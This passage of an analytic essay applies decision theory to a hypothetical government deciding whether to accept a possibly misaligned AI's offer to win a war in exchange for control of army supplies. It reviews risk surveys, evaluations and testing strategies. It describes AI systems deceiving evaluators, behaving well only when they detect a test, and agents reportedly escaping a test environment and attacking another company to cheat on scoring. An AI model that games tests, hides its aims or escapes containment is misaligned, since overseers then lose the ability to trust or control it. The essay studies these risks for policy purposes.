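With a fixed payoff for refusing, all six rules agree on accepting only if the break-even probability is above 1, because maximin treats the probability of misalignment as 1. The break-even probability is above 1 when defeat is worse than the AI-caused catastrophe, and accepting then dominates refusing, so the government needs none of the rules. If it sets maximin aside, the other five agree on accepting when the break-even probability is above one half and above every probability in the range, as in Case C.

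All six rules recommend refusing when the break-even probability is below the best guess, the midpoint of the range and one half, since the numbers the other rules use are at least as high. The negotiated peace worth 95, with its break-even probability of 0.05, meets this condition. If accepting is the default, the break-even probability must also be below the bottom of the range, or the status-quo rule will recommend keeping the AI.

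Evidence about the AI can't make all six rules agree in Case A. If investigators showed that the whole range of probabilities for misalignment lay below 0.6, every rule except maximin would recommend accepting. If they showed that it lay above 0.6, every rule except minimax regret without probabilities would recommend refusing. In Case B the break-even probability is below one half, so evidence that misalignment has at least a 6 per cent probability would lead all six to recommend refusing.

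## Can the probability of misalignment be credibly estimated?

If the government had a single credible probability of misalignment, the rules that use a probability range would all lead to the same choice as maximizing expected value. The case for using them therefore depends on the claim that nobody can provide such a probability. Economists have argued about claims of this kind for a century.

### Is there always a probability?

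Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes thought that some events could not be assigned a probability. In a passage Sunstein quotes, Keynes wrote that roulette was not uncertain in his sense and that the weather was only moderately so. But for the prospect of a European war, or the price of copper in twenty years, he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

Savage and Friedman took the other side, holding that choices always reveal a probability. The economists Hirshleifer and Riley called Knight's distinction sterile, arguing that nobody ever knows a true objective probability, so every decision-maker has to rely on degrees of belief.

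The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Savage's theorem is about whether a person's choices are consistent and Knight asked whether the number has any basis outside that person's own judgment. Keynes also cared how much evidence supports an estimate. He would have wanted to distinguish a minister who says 0.3 after studying a thousand similar systems from one who says 0.3 on a hunch.

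Keynes knew that people have to act anyway, and he described how they do it. They assume that the future will resemble the present, trust the opinion reflected in current prices, or copy what everyone else thinks. He expected all these techniques to collapse when people know very little about the future.

Sunstein takes a middle position, in which most real problems leave a bounded range of possible values, and that range is often enough to decide. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it without a more precise estimate. A range doesn't settle the decision when it includes values on both sides of the cost. The government can use this approach if the evidence can narrow the range for the probability of misalignment until it lies entirely above or below the break-even probability.

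### What experts and forecasters say

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. The median respondent put the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

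In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that work well in geopolitics, estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 and spent months trying to persuade one another. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered, before it began, a question similar to the one AI Impacts asked.

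| Who answered | Median | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | mean 18%; about a quarter gave at least 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | mean 16% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% | middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | middle half from almost 0 to 1% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | 40–60% | mean 50.5% |

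The highest median is more than 100 times the lowest. Both the questions and the respondents differed, and the Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Researchers may be a skewed sample too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. If rewording a question can shift a date by 56 years, it could plausibly shift an estimate of the probability of catastrophe too.

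Only about one in ten of the researchers invited by AI Impacts replied. Dominitz and Manski describe missing answers as an identification problem, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and work out what the data imply under weak assumptions. Of the researchers who answered, 51 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If we assume nothing about those who didn't answer, the share of all invited researchers who would put it that high could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 per cent. If we assume that the share among those who didn't answer is within 20 percentage points of the share among those who did, the overall share lies between 33 and 69 per cent. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

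Replying to criticisms of the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its robustness. She may well be right that it measures researchers' opinions better than critics think. But the government wants to know about an AI, and even a perfect survey would not show whether the researchers had any good way to form their opinions.

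Agreement can be misleading for the same reason. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 survey's question, word for word, to 241 language models, and their answers converged on 10 per cent. The models were probably repeating what they had learned about polls of experts, which is the copying that Keynes described. A cabinet that consulted all 241 would therefore learn little more than it would from reading a single survey.

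### The surveys answer a different question

These figures are estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. The government needs the probability that one particular system is misaligned, and it can't derive that from these figures without further guesses.

An expert's survey answer about the chance of catastrophe doesn't determine how likely she thinks misalignment is, even in the simplified case of a single system. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and attributes half of it to misalignment and half to human misuse. For misalignment to cause a catastrophe, the system has to be misaligned and gain enough power to do the damage. She must therefore put the chance of misalignment at about 6 per cent if she thinks a misaligned system would gain that power nine times in ten, but at 50 per cent if she thinks it would do so only one time in ten.

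Other studies define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion among its examples of a catastrophic outcome, so its estimates are not comparable with those from surveys about extinction. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI for the study. They gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. With practical countermeasures, five risks stayed above that level, including environmental harm and unemployment.

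The government also knows that this AI has offered to win a war in exchange for control of the army's supplies, which no survey respondent was told. If misaligned systems are more likely than aligned ones to make such an offer, the offer is evidence of misalignment. Starting from 0.3, the probability of misalignment rises to 0.46 if misaligned systems are twice as likely to make the offer, and to the break-even value of 0.6 if they are three and a half times as likely. If both kinds of system are equally likely to make it, the probability stays at 0.3. Nobody has data on how likely either kind is to make such an offer.

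### Insiders' estimates and developers' ratings

People who work on AI have seen more of these systems than most survey respondents. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and those who agreed to talk tended to have something to say.

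Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, also thinks 10 per cent within a decade is not unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he said in the same interview, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks are compatible if he meant only that the evidence doesn't rule out 10 per cent. In that case, the figure is one value within a range rather than his best guess, and people who quote it as an estimate make it sound more precise than he intended.

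Developers also assess their own systems. Anthropic's system cards of July and September 2026, documents that describe new models and their risks, use words such as "very low" and "low". Such words are hard to compare with 0.6. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example of how differently people read such terms. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for figures about a thousand times lower.

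A low rating may also depend on conditions that the war would remove. A developer can judge a system's risk to be low because staff monitor it, or because it can't yet do much harm, but neither is evidence that its aims are good. The government proposes to put the AI in charge of depots and communications that its generals can't fully check. Developers also have a commercial interest in the rating. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of what she says, because an AI company pays her.

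### Why a test rate is not a probability of betrayal

Tests can measure how often models behave in a given way, which surveys can't. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) mentions one study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85 per cent of the time, and another in which models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Lohn thinks such studies help but that most of the work remains to be done. The nuclear simulations had two opposing sides, as in the Cold War around 1960, and can't show how a crisis among today's several powers would develop or how far leaders would defer to an AI's advice.

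If a system takes unauthorised action in 30 per cent of test runs, it doesn't follow that its probability of being misaligned is 0.3. In the war example, the AI's aims are a fixed fact about one system. Such a system may misbehave in every situation of a certain kind and never in any other, so the risk depends on whether an army's supply network is a situation of that kind.

More tests of the same sort won't answer this. Dominitz and Manski make a similar point that a larger medical trial still can't show what would have happened to a patient under the treatment she did not receive. If the AI behaved well in 1,000 tests, and each test were just like the war, we could be 95 per cent confident that it would misbehave in less than about 0.3 per cent of such cases. But if it could always tell a test from the war, and a misaligned AI would behave well whenever it knew it was being tested, the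 tests would reveal nothing about its aims.

Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Evaluators often look for situations in which a model could do serious harm, so the rate of misbehavior they find can be far higher than the rate in ordinary use. We therefore can't treat a test rate as an upper or lower limit on the probability of betrayal in a war.

The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss because they happened on real networks. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it.

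Dividing 700 by 1,200 does not give a sound estimate of the chance that such agents are misaligned (58 per cent), because the agents were in contact with one another and their choices were not independent. The 700 choices may be closer to one event with many participants. The agents were also trying to succeed at the task they had been given, by means their developer would have rejected, and that motive is quite different from waiting for a chance to seize a country's depots.

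Still, the episode is evidence that a leading developer's systems can act together against its wishes without its knowledge. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that the researchers running the test did not know about the attack, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. If developers can miss attacks as they happen, the number of known incidents is a minimum. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the occasions when a system had the same opportunity and did not take it, and nobody has that count.

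### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should not use any published probability of an AI catastrophe. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Researchers have compared AI with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these have little bearing on whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system.
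- **A theory.** Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate how often a large one should occur. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable model exists.
- **Judgement.** Without cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only a personal estimate, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record, which might otherwise justify trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons, is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts, except never below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better. That method also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then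 happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

This objection is strongest for small probabilities. A forecaster who never went below 30 per cent would be caught within a few thousand forecasts. The objection therefore matters a great deal if a catastrophe is so bad that the break-even probability is 0.055, but much less if the break-even probability is 0.6. Even in the second case, a forecaster with a good record on elections might not be good at judging an AI's aims.

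A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably make things worse. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, so they examine only the reasons why estimates might be too high. Even if this is right for regulation, it doesn't help the government in the war. Accepting the help and refusing it would both do enormous harm to people who had no say, so neither side can claim that the other has to prove its case.

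Another reader objected that these probabilities combine the danger with people's efforts to prevent it. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline, because developers make systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A forecast of 5 per cent might mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but the forecaster expects people to prevent it. The government needs the probability of catastrophe if it accepts the offer, which may be far higher than a forecast that assumes sensible precautions.

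Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The first reader added that such policies should do some good if the risk is high. These requirements are close to those of robust decision making. The limited offer, with army crews at the depots, might meet them, since it did better than refusing at every probability in the government's range.

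### Recording what nobody knows

Lohn agrees that a single number is misleading, but he would supplement it rather than drop it. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star might be one third. The evidence guarantees a star on only one of the six sides, so what he calls the Belief in a star is one sixth. Up to four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility is four sixths. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures our ignorance.

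For the government's partly counted urn, the probability of misalignment ranges from 0.1 (the Belief) to 0.7 (the Plausibility). Lohn writes this as the triplet [0.1, 0.3, 0.6], representing the evidence for misalignment, the evidence against it and ignorance. He wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as how likely a catastrophe is.

The answers might show that people disagree less than they seem to. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Both groups could have the same Belief of 0.0005 if the sceptics thought they had a lot of evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group thought that almost everything was unknown. Lohn does not claim that the groups meant this, and their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for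 a catastrophe.

Combining experts' estimates is harder. The next table applies three of the methods Lohn describes to the estimates of the head of intelligence (0.1) and the chief scientist (0.7), assuming that neither admits any ignorance.

| Method | Result for misalignment |
|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, which treats the experts as independent and discards the conflict between them | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic pooling, for experts who judge the same evidence | 0.34 |
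| Yager's rule, which counts the conflict between them as ignorance | Belief 0.07, Plausibility 0.73 |

The first two results are well below 0.6 and favour accepting the help. The third barely changes the government's position. Lohn admits that having several methods with varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. He also acknowledges that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. His method is useful for identifying what the ministers disagree about, but it can't supply evidence that none of them has.

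### Pricing imaginary disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that analysts first need a better list of what could go wrong. People tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened, a tendency it calls the Lucretius problem. The paper proposes a remedy borrowed from terrorism insurance. An American programme has required insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb attack that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, given a specified amount of explosive and wind direction.

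For AI, the procedure would run in a cycle:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that an AI causes or assists.
2. Underwriters, whose profession is pricing insurance, estimate how probable the story is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile they keep track of real events and update their estimates of those too.
4. The agency combines the results into a revised estimate of the risk.
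5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle repeats.

Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to work independently. They defend the procedure with a mathematical model whose simplest version adds up the losses from catastrophes over time:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. On their assumptions, repeated speculation gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. They also expect it to calm some fears, because a vaguely feared catastrophe may look less likely once someone has to spell out how it would happen. They accept that speculation can't remove deep ambiguity.

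The insurance precedent supports relying on underwriters to estimate losses, but not probabilities. The Atlanta exercise was mainly about losses, which insurers can estimate because they know what buildings and medical care cost. Here the government has already put a value on the catastrophe. It still needs the probability, but underwriters have no more past cases to base an estimate on than anyone else.

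Stories of betrayal could also raise the bottom of the range but never lower the top. Suppose underwriters give three separate accounts of how the AI might betray the government probabilities of 4, 3 and 2 per cent. If they are right, the total probability of betrayal is at least 9 per cent, and further stories of betrayal can only add to it. To lower the top, the agency would have to commission stories in which the AI wins the war and then hands back the depots, and ask for their probabilities too. Adding detail to a story makes its losses easier to estimate but the story itself less probable, so even a large collection might cover only a small part of what could happen.

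### Does the range straddle the break-even probability?

Forecasts of extinction are most relevant to the two calculations of how much extinction risk would be acceptable in exchange for advanced AI. In Bostrom's basic calculation, a risk of up to 97 per cent is acceptable. The middle half of AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 per cent, so they could disagree about the risk and still agree to go ahead. Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a risk of only up to 0.28 per cent when risk aversion is 1.5. At that threshold, an expert with an estimate of 0.25 per cent would go ahead and a superforecaster with the group's median estimate of 0.38 per cent would not, although hardly anyone would claim to be able to tell those two probabilities apart.

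For the war, the evidence only loosely limits the probability of misalignment. After the incidents of 2026, a probability close to zero is hard to defend for a powerful system that asks for control of an army's supplies. A probability above one half is also hard to rule out, because that would require knowing how often misaligned systems make such offers. A range from a few per cent to above 60 per cent seems about right, though this is a judgement rather than the result of a calculation. The example's range of 0.1 to 0.7 was made up, but the evidence doesn't show that it is too wide.

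Such a range includes the break-even probability of 0.6. It probably also includes 0.055, the break-even probability when the catastrophe is worth −1000, unless the ministers can show that the bottom of the range is higher than that. It doesn't reach 0.95, the break-even probability when defeat is almost as bad as the catastrophe, so in that case the advisers' disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

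In the running example, the ministers only need good reason to believe that this AI's probability of misalignment is below 60 per cent. That is a much weaker claim than an answer to the question forecasters argue about most, whether the risk is nearer to 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. Evidence about this particular system is more likely than another survey to support the weaker claim.

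## Testing the AI first and delaying acceptance

So far the government has had to accept or refuse at once. But its army can hold for perhaps two months, so it could spend some of that time investigating the AI. Waiting would delay victory and increase its losses, but the government might discover that the AI is misaligned before handing over depots and communications it could not take back.

### The value of waiting

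In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry gave a reason to delay irreversible steps. Suppose a developer wants to build on a wilderness. If people preserve the land, they can still build on it later if they learn that it has little value, but once they build, they can't restore it even if they learn that it was precious. Preserving it for now therefore has an extra value, even for someone who isn't averse to risk. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

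Suppose a delay would reveal for certain whether the AI is aligned, but would take d points off the value of victory. The government would then accept an aligned AI's help and refuse a misaligned one's. With a best guess of 0.3, waiting is worth

0.7 × (100 − d) + 0.3 × 40 = 82 − 0.7d

Accepting at once is worth 70 points, so waiting is better if d is less than about 17. If waiting caused no loss, the information would be worth 12 points, because it would give a 0.3 chance of avoiding a 40-point loss.

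The drawback of waiting may instead be the risk of losing the war. If the front collapses before the answer arrives, the government gets 40 instead of 100. It should still wait if the chance of a collapse is below about 29 per cent.

The other rules tolerate longer delays.

| Rule | Wait if the delay takes less than this off victory | If it takes more |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 17 | Accept at once |
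| Minimax regret over the range | 27 | Accept at once |
| Minimax regret without probabilities | 40 | Accept at once |
| Maxmin expected utility | 60 | Refuse |
| Status-quo rule, refusing as default | 60 | Refuse |
| Maximin | 60 | Refuse |

Maximin by itself ranks waiting and refusing equally, since the worst outcome of each is 40, but waiting dominates refusing if a delayed victory is still better than defeat. If the delay lowers the payoff by less than 17 points, all six rules rank waiting first, even though they differ on whether accepting or refusing immediately is better.

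Arrow and Fisher's argument for delay assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not development goes ahead, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*. But an AI that sits unused may reveal nothing about its aims. If the ministers can learn about it only by using it, waiting is pointless and a small trial would teach them more. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for delay holds more widely than most economists had recognised, but that it fails for choosers who are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later, which could include a government whose front line is collapsing.

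### A test that a misaligned AI might pass

Real tests are rarely conclusive. Suppose an aligned AI passes a certain test 95 per cent of the time. A misaligned AI passes somewhere between 10 and 95 per cent of the time, because it may recognise the test and behave well until it is over. If p is the probability of misalignment before the test and f is the misaligned AI's pass rate, the probability after a pass is

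pf / (pf + 0.95(1 − p))

The probability of misalignment after a pass is lowest, at about 0.01, when p is 0.1 and f is 0.10, and highest, at 0.7, when p is 0.7 and f is 0.95. A pass therefore changes the range from 0.1–0.7 to about 0.01–0.7. The upper end doesn't change because a pass provides no evidence about alignment if misaligned systems pass as often as aligned ones.

A government that follows expected value also needs a best guess for the pass rate. If it guesses 0.5, its estimated probability of misalignment falls from 0.3 to 0.18 after a pass and rises to 0.81 after a failure, so it accepts after a pass and refuses after a failure. This plan has an expected value of about 74, compared with 70 for accepting without a test. The test is worth about a third as much as conclusive evidence, and it justifies a delay that lowers the value of victory by up to about 6 points.

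Under maxmin expected utility, the government refuses whether the AI passes or fails, because even after a pass, accepting is worth only 30 at the highest probability of misalignment in the range. Since the result can't change its decision, it has no reason to run the test. Under minimax regret without probabilities, the test helps a little, because accepting only after a pass lowers the largest regret from 40 to 38.

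The calculation above updates every probability in the range separately. Another method keeps only the probabilities under which the observed result was most likely, then updates those. A pass is most likely if misaligned systems pass 95 per cent of the time, so the ministers would treat it as no evidence and the range would stay at 0.1 to 0.7. A failure leaves the single figure of 0.98, so they would treat it as nearly conclusive evidence of misalignment.

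Whether maxmin expected utility gives too little weight to a passed test here depends on why the ministers included the figure of 95 per cent. If they have real grounds for thinking that a misaligned AI might recognise the test every time, they are right not to be reassured by a pass. If they included the figure only because nobody had ruled it out, then whether they lose the war depends on a possibility for which they have no evidence.

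### Tests that would lower the top of the range

A test can change the decision of a government that follows maxmin expected utility only if there is a credible upper limit on how often misaligned systems pass it. The table assumes that an aligned AI still passes 95 per cent of the time.

| Highest possible pass rate for a misaligned AI | Top of the range after a pass | Lowest expected value of accepting |
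|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.70 | 30 |
| 61% | 0.60 | 40 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 58 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 80 |

A limit just below 61 per cent is enough for the government to accept after a pass. A mediocre test would therefore be good enough if the ministers could show that it met this limit.

Researchers could show this by running the test on systems they had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If 40 out of 100 passed, the ministers could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than half of such systems would pass. That limit applies to the AI in the war only if it is no better at hiding its aims than the trained systems were, and an AI that can out-plan the general staff may well be better. A test that looked exactly like a real handover would also help, because an AI can't behave differently for a test it doesn't recognise. Examining the AI's internal workings might help too,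 if researchers could read its aims there without relying on its behaviour.

Repeating a weaker test helps only if the results are independent. Suppose misaligned systems pass at most 80 per cent of the time. Three independent passes would lower the top of the range to 0.58. But an AI that recognises the first test will probably recognise the next two, in which case the second and third passes add almost nothing.

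### Breaking a plan or declining to listen

Information can even leave an ambiguity-averse government worse off. Suppose the government knows that the probability of misalignment is exactly 0.3. Accepting is then worth 70 under maxmin expected utility too, so it plans to accept. A defector who worked on the AI offers to say whether it is misaligned. He may be honest, or the enemy may have sent him, so the probability that he is right could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

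Whether he says the AI is aligned or misaligned, the probability of misalignment could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.79, because he may be reliably wrong. Accepting could then be worth as little as 21, so the government refuses and gets 40. By its own standard, it would have done better not to let him speak. Statisticians call this widening of the range "dilation". A government that follows expected value and thinks he is as likely to be wrong as right would ignore him and accept.

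Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use examples of this kind to argue that Ellsberg's respondents were making a mistake. Their urn holds 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow, but the argument works the same way with Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. Before the draw, an ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", since she knows that 60 balls win. Suppose she then learns that the ball is not yellow. The choice is now between red and black, and she prefers red, because the urn may contain no black balls at all. She has three ways to deal with this conflict:

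- If she doesn't foresee it, she may pay a dollar to postpone her choice until she knows whether the ball is yellow, intending to bet on "black or yellow". She then switches to "red or yellow", which she could have had for nothing, and is a dollar worse off whatever the colour.
- If she foresees it, she may prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow, even when the information is free.
- If she can bind herself to her plan, her later choice may depend on money she has already spent. Suppose she can buy a $100 prize on yellow before the draw. At a price of $30 she buys it and plans to bet on black as well. At $40 she doesn't buy it and plans to bet on red. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, the remaining bets are the same in both cases, but she makes different ones.

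Al-Najjar and Weinstein count a choice as rational if the person would stand by it after someone explained its consequences. They expect most people to find all three results embarrassing.

*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Siniscalchi 2009) replies that these results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity, including declining free information. In the defector's case, the trade-off is between his answer, which is worth little, and a plan that the government values at 70 but would abandon if it heard him. When information is good, an ambiguity-averse government wants it more than others do. Under maxmin expected utility, the government would give up almost 60 points of victory for conclusive evidence, compared with only 17 under expected value. Nehring goes further and argues that robust choice depends on context and can legitimately break the usual consistency conditions.

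A chooser can also work backwards, predicting what she will do after each possible result and then picking the best plan that she will actually carry out. This protects her from paying for nothing, but she may still decline information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her with a smoker who flushes away his cigarettes because he can't argue himself out of a craving. They see no excuse for her precautions, since she could change the way she thinks about uncertainty. But if she has good reasons for her attitude to ambiguity, the fact that it has a drawback doesn't seem enough by itself to show that she should give it up.

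Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that their criticism doesn't apply to minimax regret or Bewley's approach. Under Bewley's status-quo rule, a government that treats its plan as the default would still accept after hearing the defector, because refusing is not better at every probability in the new range.

They think Ellsberg's results arise because people are cautious about unknown odds, which in real life someone else can often rig, and that this caution is sensible when that is true. A misaligned AI could rig its own test by behaving well, so even these critics could accept that the ministers should distrust a pass. But a government that follows expected value would then return to its original best guess of 0.3, at which it still accepts the AI's help.

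### Recommendations that carry a guarantee

The ministers may be unable to judge the test results themselves and have to rely on an analyst. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, study an analyst who recommends an action together with a certificate, an upper limit on the loss from that action that holds with at least a stated probability. The person who receives it also has a safe default with a known loss. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, and she follows the recommendation only when the certified limit is no higher than the default's loss, then

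expected loss ≤ default's loss + error rate × (1 − default's loss)

To apply this to the war, let victory be a loss of 0, defeat 0.6 and the catastrophe 1. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the government's expected loss is at most 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.62. On the original scale, its policy is worth at least 38, which is only 2 points less than refusing.

A certificate with that error rate requires a test that a misaligned AI passes no more than 5 per cent of the time. With the imperfect test above, a misaligned AI can pass 95 per cent of the time, and the same formula then guarantees a value of only 2. The ministers can therefore use the formula to work out how strong a test they should ask for, but it doesn't solve the problem of an AI that behaves well when tested.

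Andrews and Chen accept that someone who cares only about the worst case, and faces enough ambiguity, will take the default. A government that follows maximin would reject even the 5 per cent certificate, because 38 is less than 40. Under maxmin expected utility with the range of 0.1 to 0.7, the government would use the certificate, since accepting after a pass and refusing after a failure is worth at least 56. For some choosers who weigh their expected loss against the worst case, the best policy is to follow every recommendation whose certified limit is below the default's loss, and those slightly above it only some of the time.

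The guarantee holds only if the losses have a known maximum, so someone who thinks an AI-caused catastrophe could be worse without limit can't use it in this form. The loss from defeat must also be known and must not depend on the AI's aims. The certificate must be valid, although the analyst need not share the government's goals. Andrews and Chen suggest that an analyst could prove good faith by selling insurance that pays out whenever the loss exceeds the certified limit. This could work for a housing programme, one of their applications, but after an AI-caused catastrophe there may be nobody left to collect the insurance.

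The 5 per cent is the share of misaligned AIs that the test misses, not the probability that an AI that has passed is misaligned. If 99 per cent of systems that make such offers were misaligned, an AI that passed would still have about an 84 per cent chance of being misaligned.

### Adaptive plans and deadlines

A plan is adaptive if it states in advance how later choices will depend on what people learn. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe during AI development will stay below a ceiling and that progress will fall no more than a year behind schedule. Nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides, so the regulator doesn't know whether it can keep both promises.

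In Gan's model, a short pause pays when

(safety knowledge gained per month) × (danger still ahead) > monthly danger of standing still

If research produces no knowledge during a pause that leaves existing AI systems in use, the pause only prolongs exposure to those systems. Early pauses tend to be worth more, because more of the danger is still ahead and current systems are less dangerous. Later pauses can be worth more if stronger systems make safety research more productive and early findings lose their value.

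Gan's numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that estimates a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if AI is developed at full speed. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as those judgements imply, no policy can keep both promises. At 69 per cent or more, putting all computing power into safety research for a year and then developing AI at the original pace would keep both. At 69 per cent, this policy would lower the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, and customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Between 57 and 69 per cent, it is not known whether any policy can keep both promises.

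The model assumes that companies obey the rule, that assessors can measure the monthly risk, and that computing power keeps growing during a pause. The result also depends on early safety research still protecting later systems. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy fails even when research is as productive as the forecasters' judgements imply. Gan calls the figures judgements, not estimates, so the useful result is the form of the condition, which is that the regulator can promise both only if it can rule out very unproductive research.

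Suppose the government in the war can test the AI for four weeks and still have time to use the plan. An aligned AI never fails a test, and a misaligned one has at least some fixed chance of failing each week, regardless of earlier results. The government will accept the AI's help after four clean weeks and refuse it after any failure. Four clean weeks bring the top of the range for the probability of misalignment below the break-even probability of 0.6 only if the weekly chance of catching a misaligned AI is at least about 10.5 per cent. If the delay also takes 10 points off the value of victory, the break-even probability falls to 0.56 and the weekly chance must be at least 14.5 per cent.

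If the ministers can't rule out that the AI recognises every test, the weekly chance of catching a misaligned AI could be zero. In that case, no number of weeks of passed tests would lower the top of their range for the probability of misalignment. They would do better to spend the first week measuring how often the test catches systems they already know to be misaligned.
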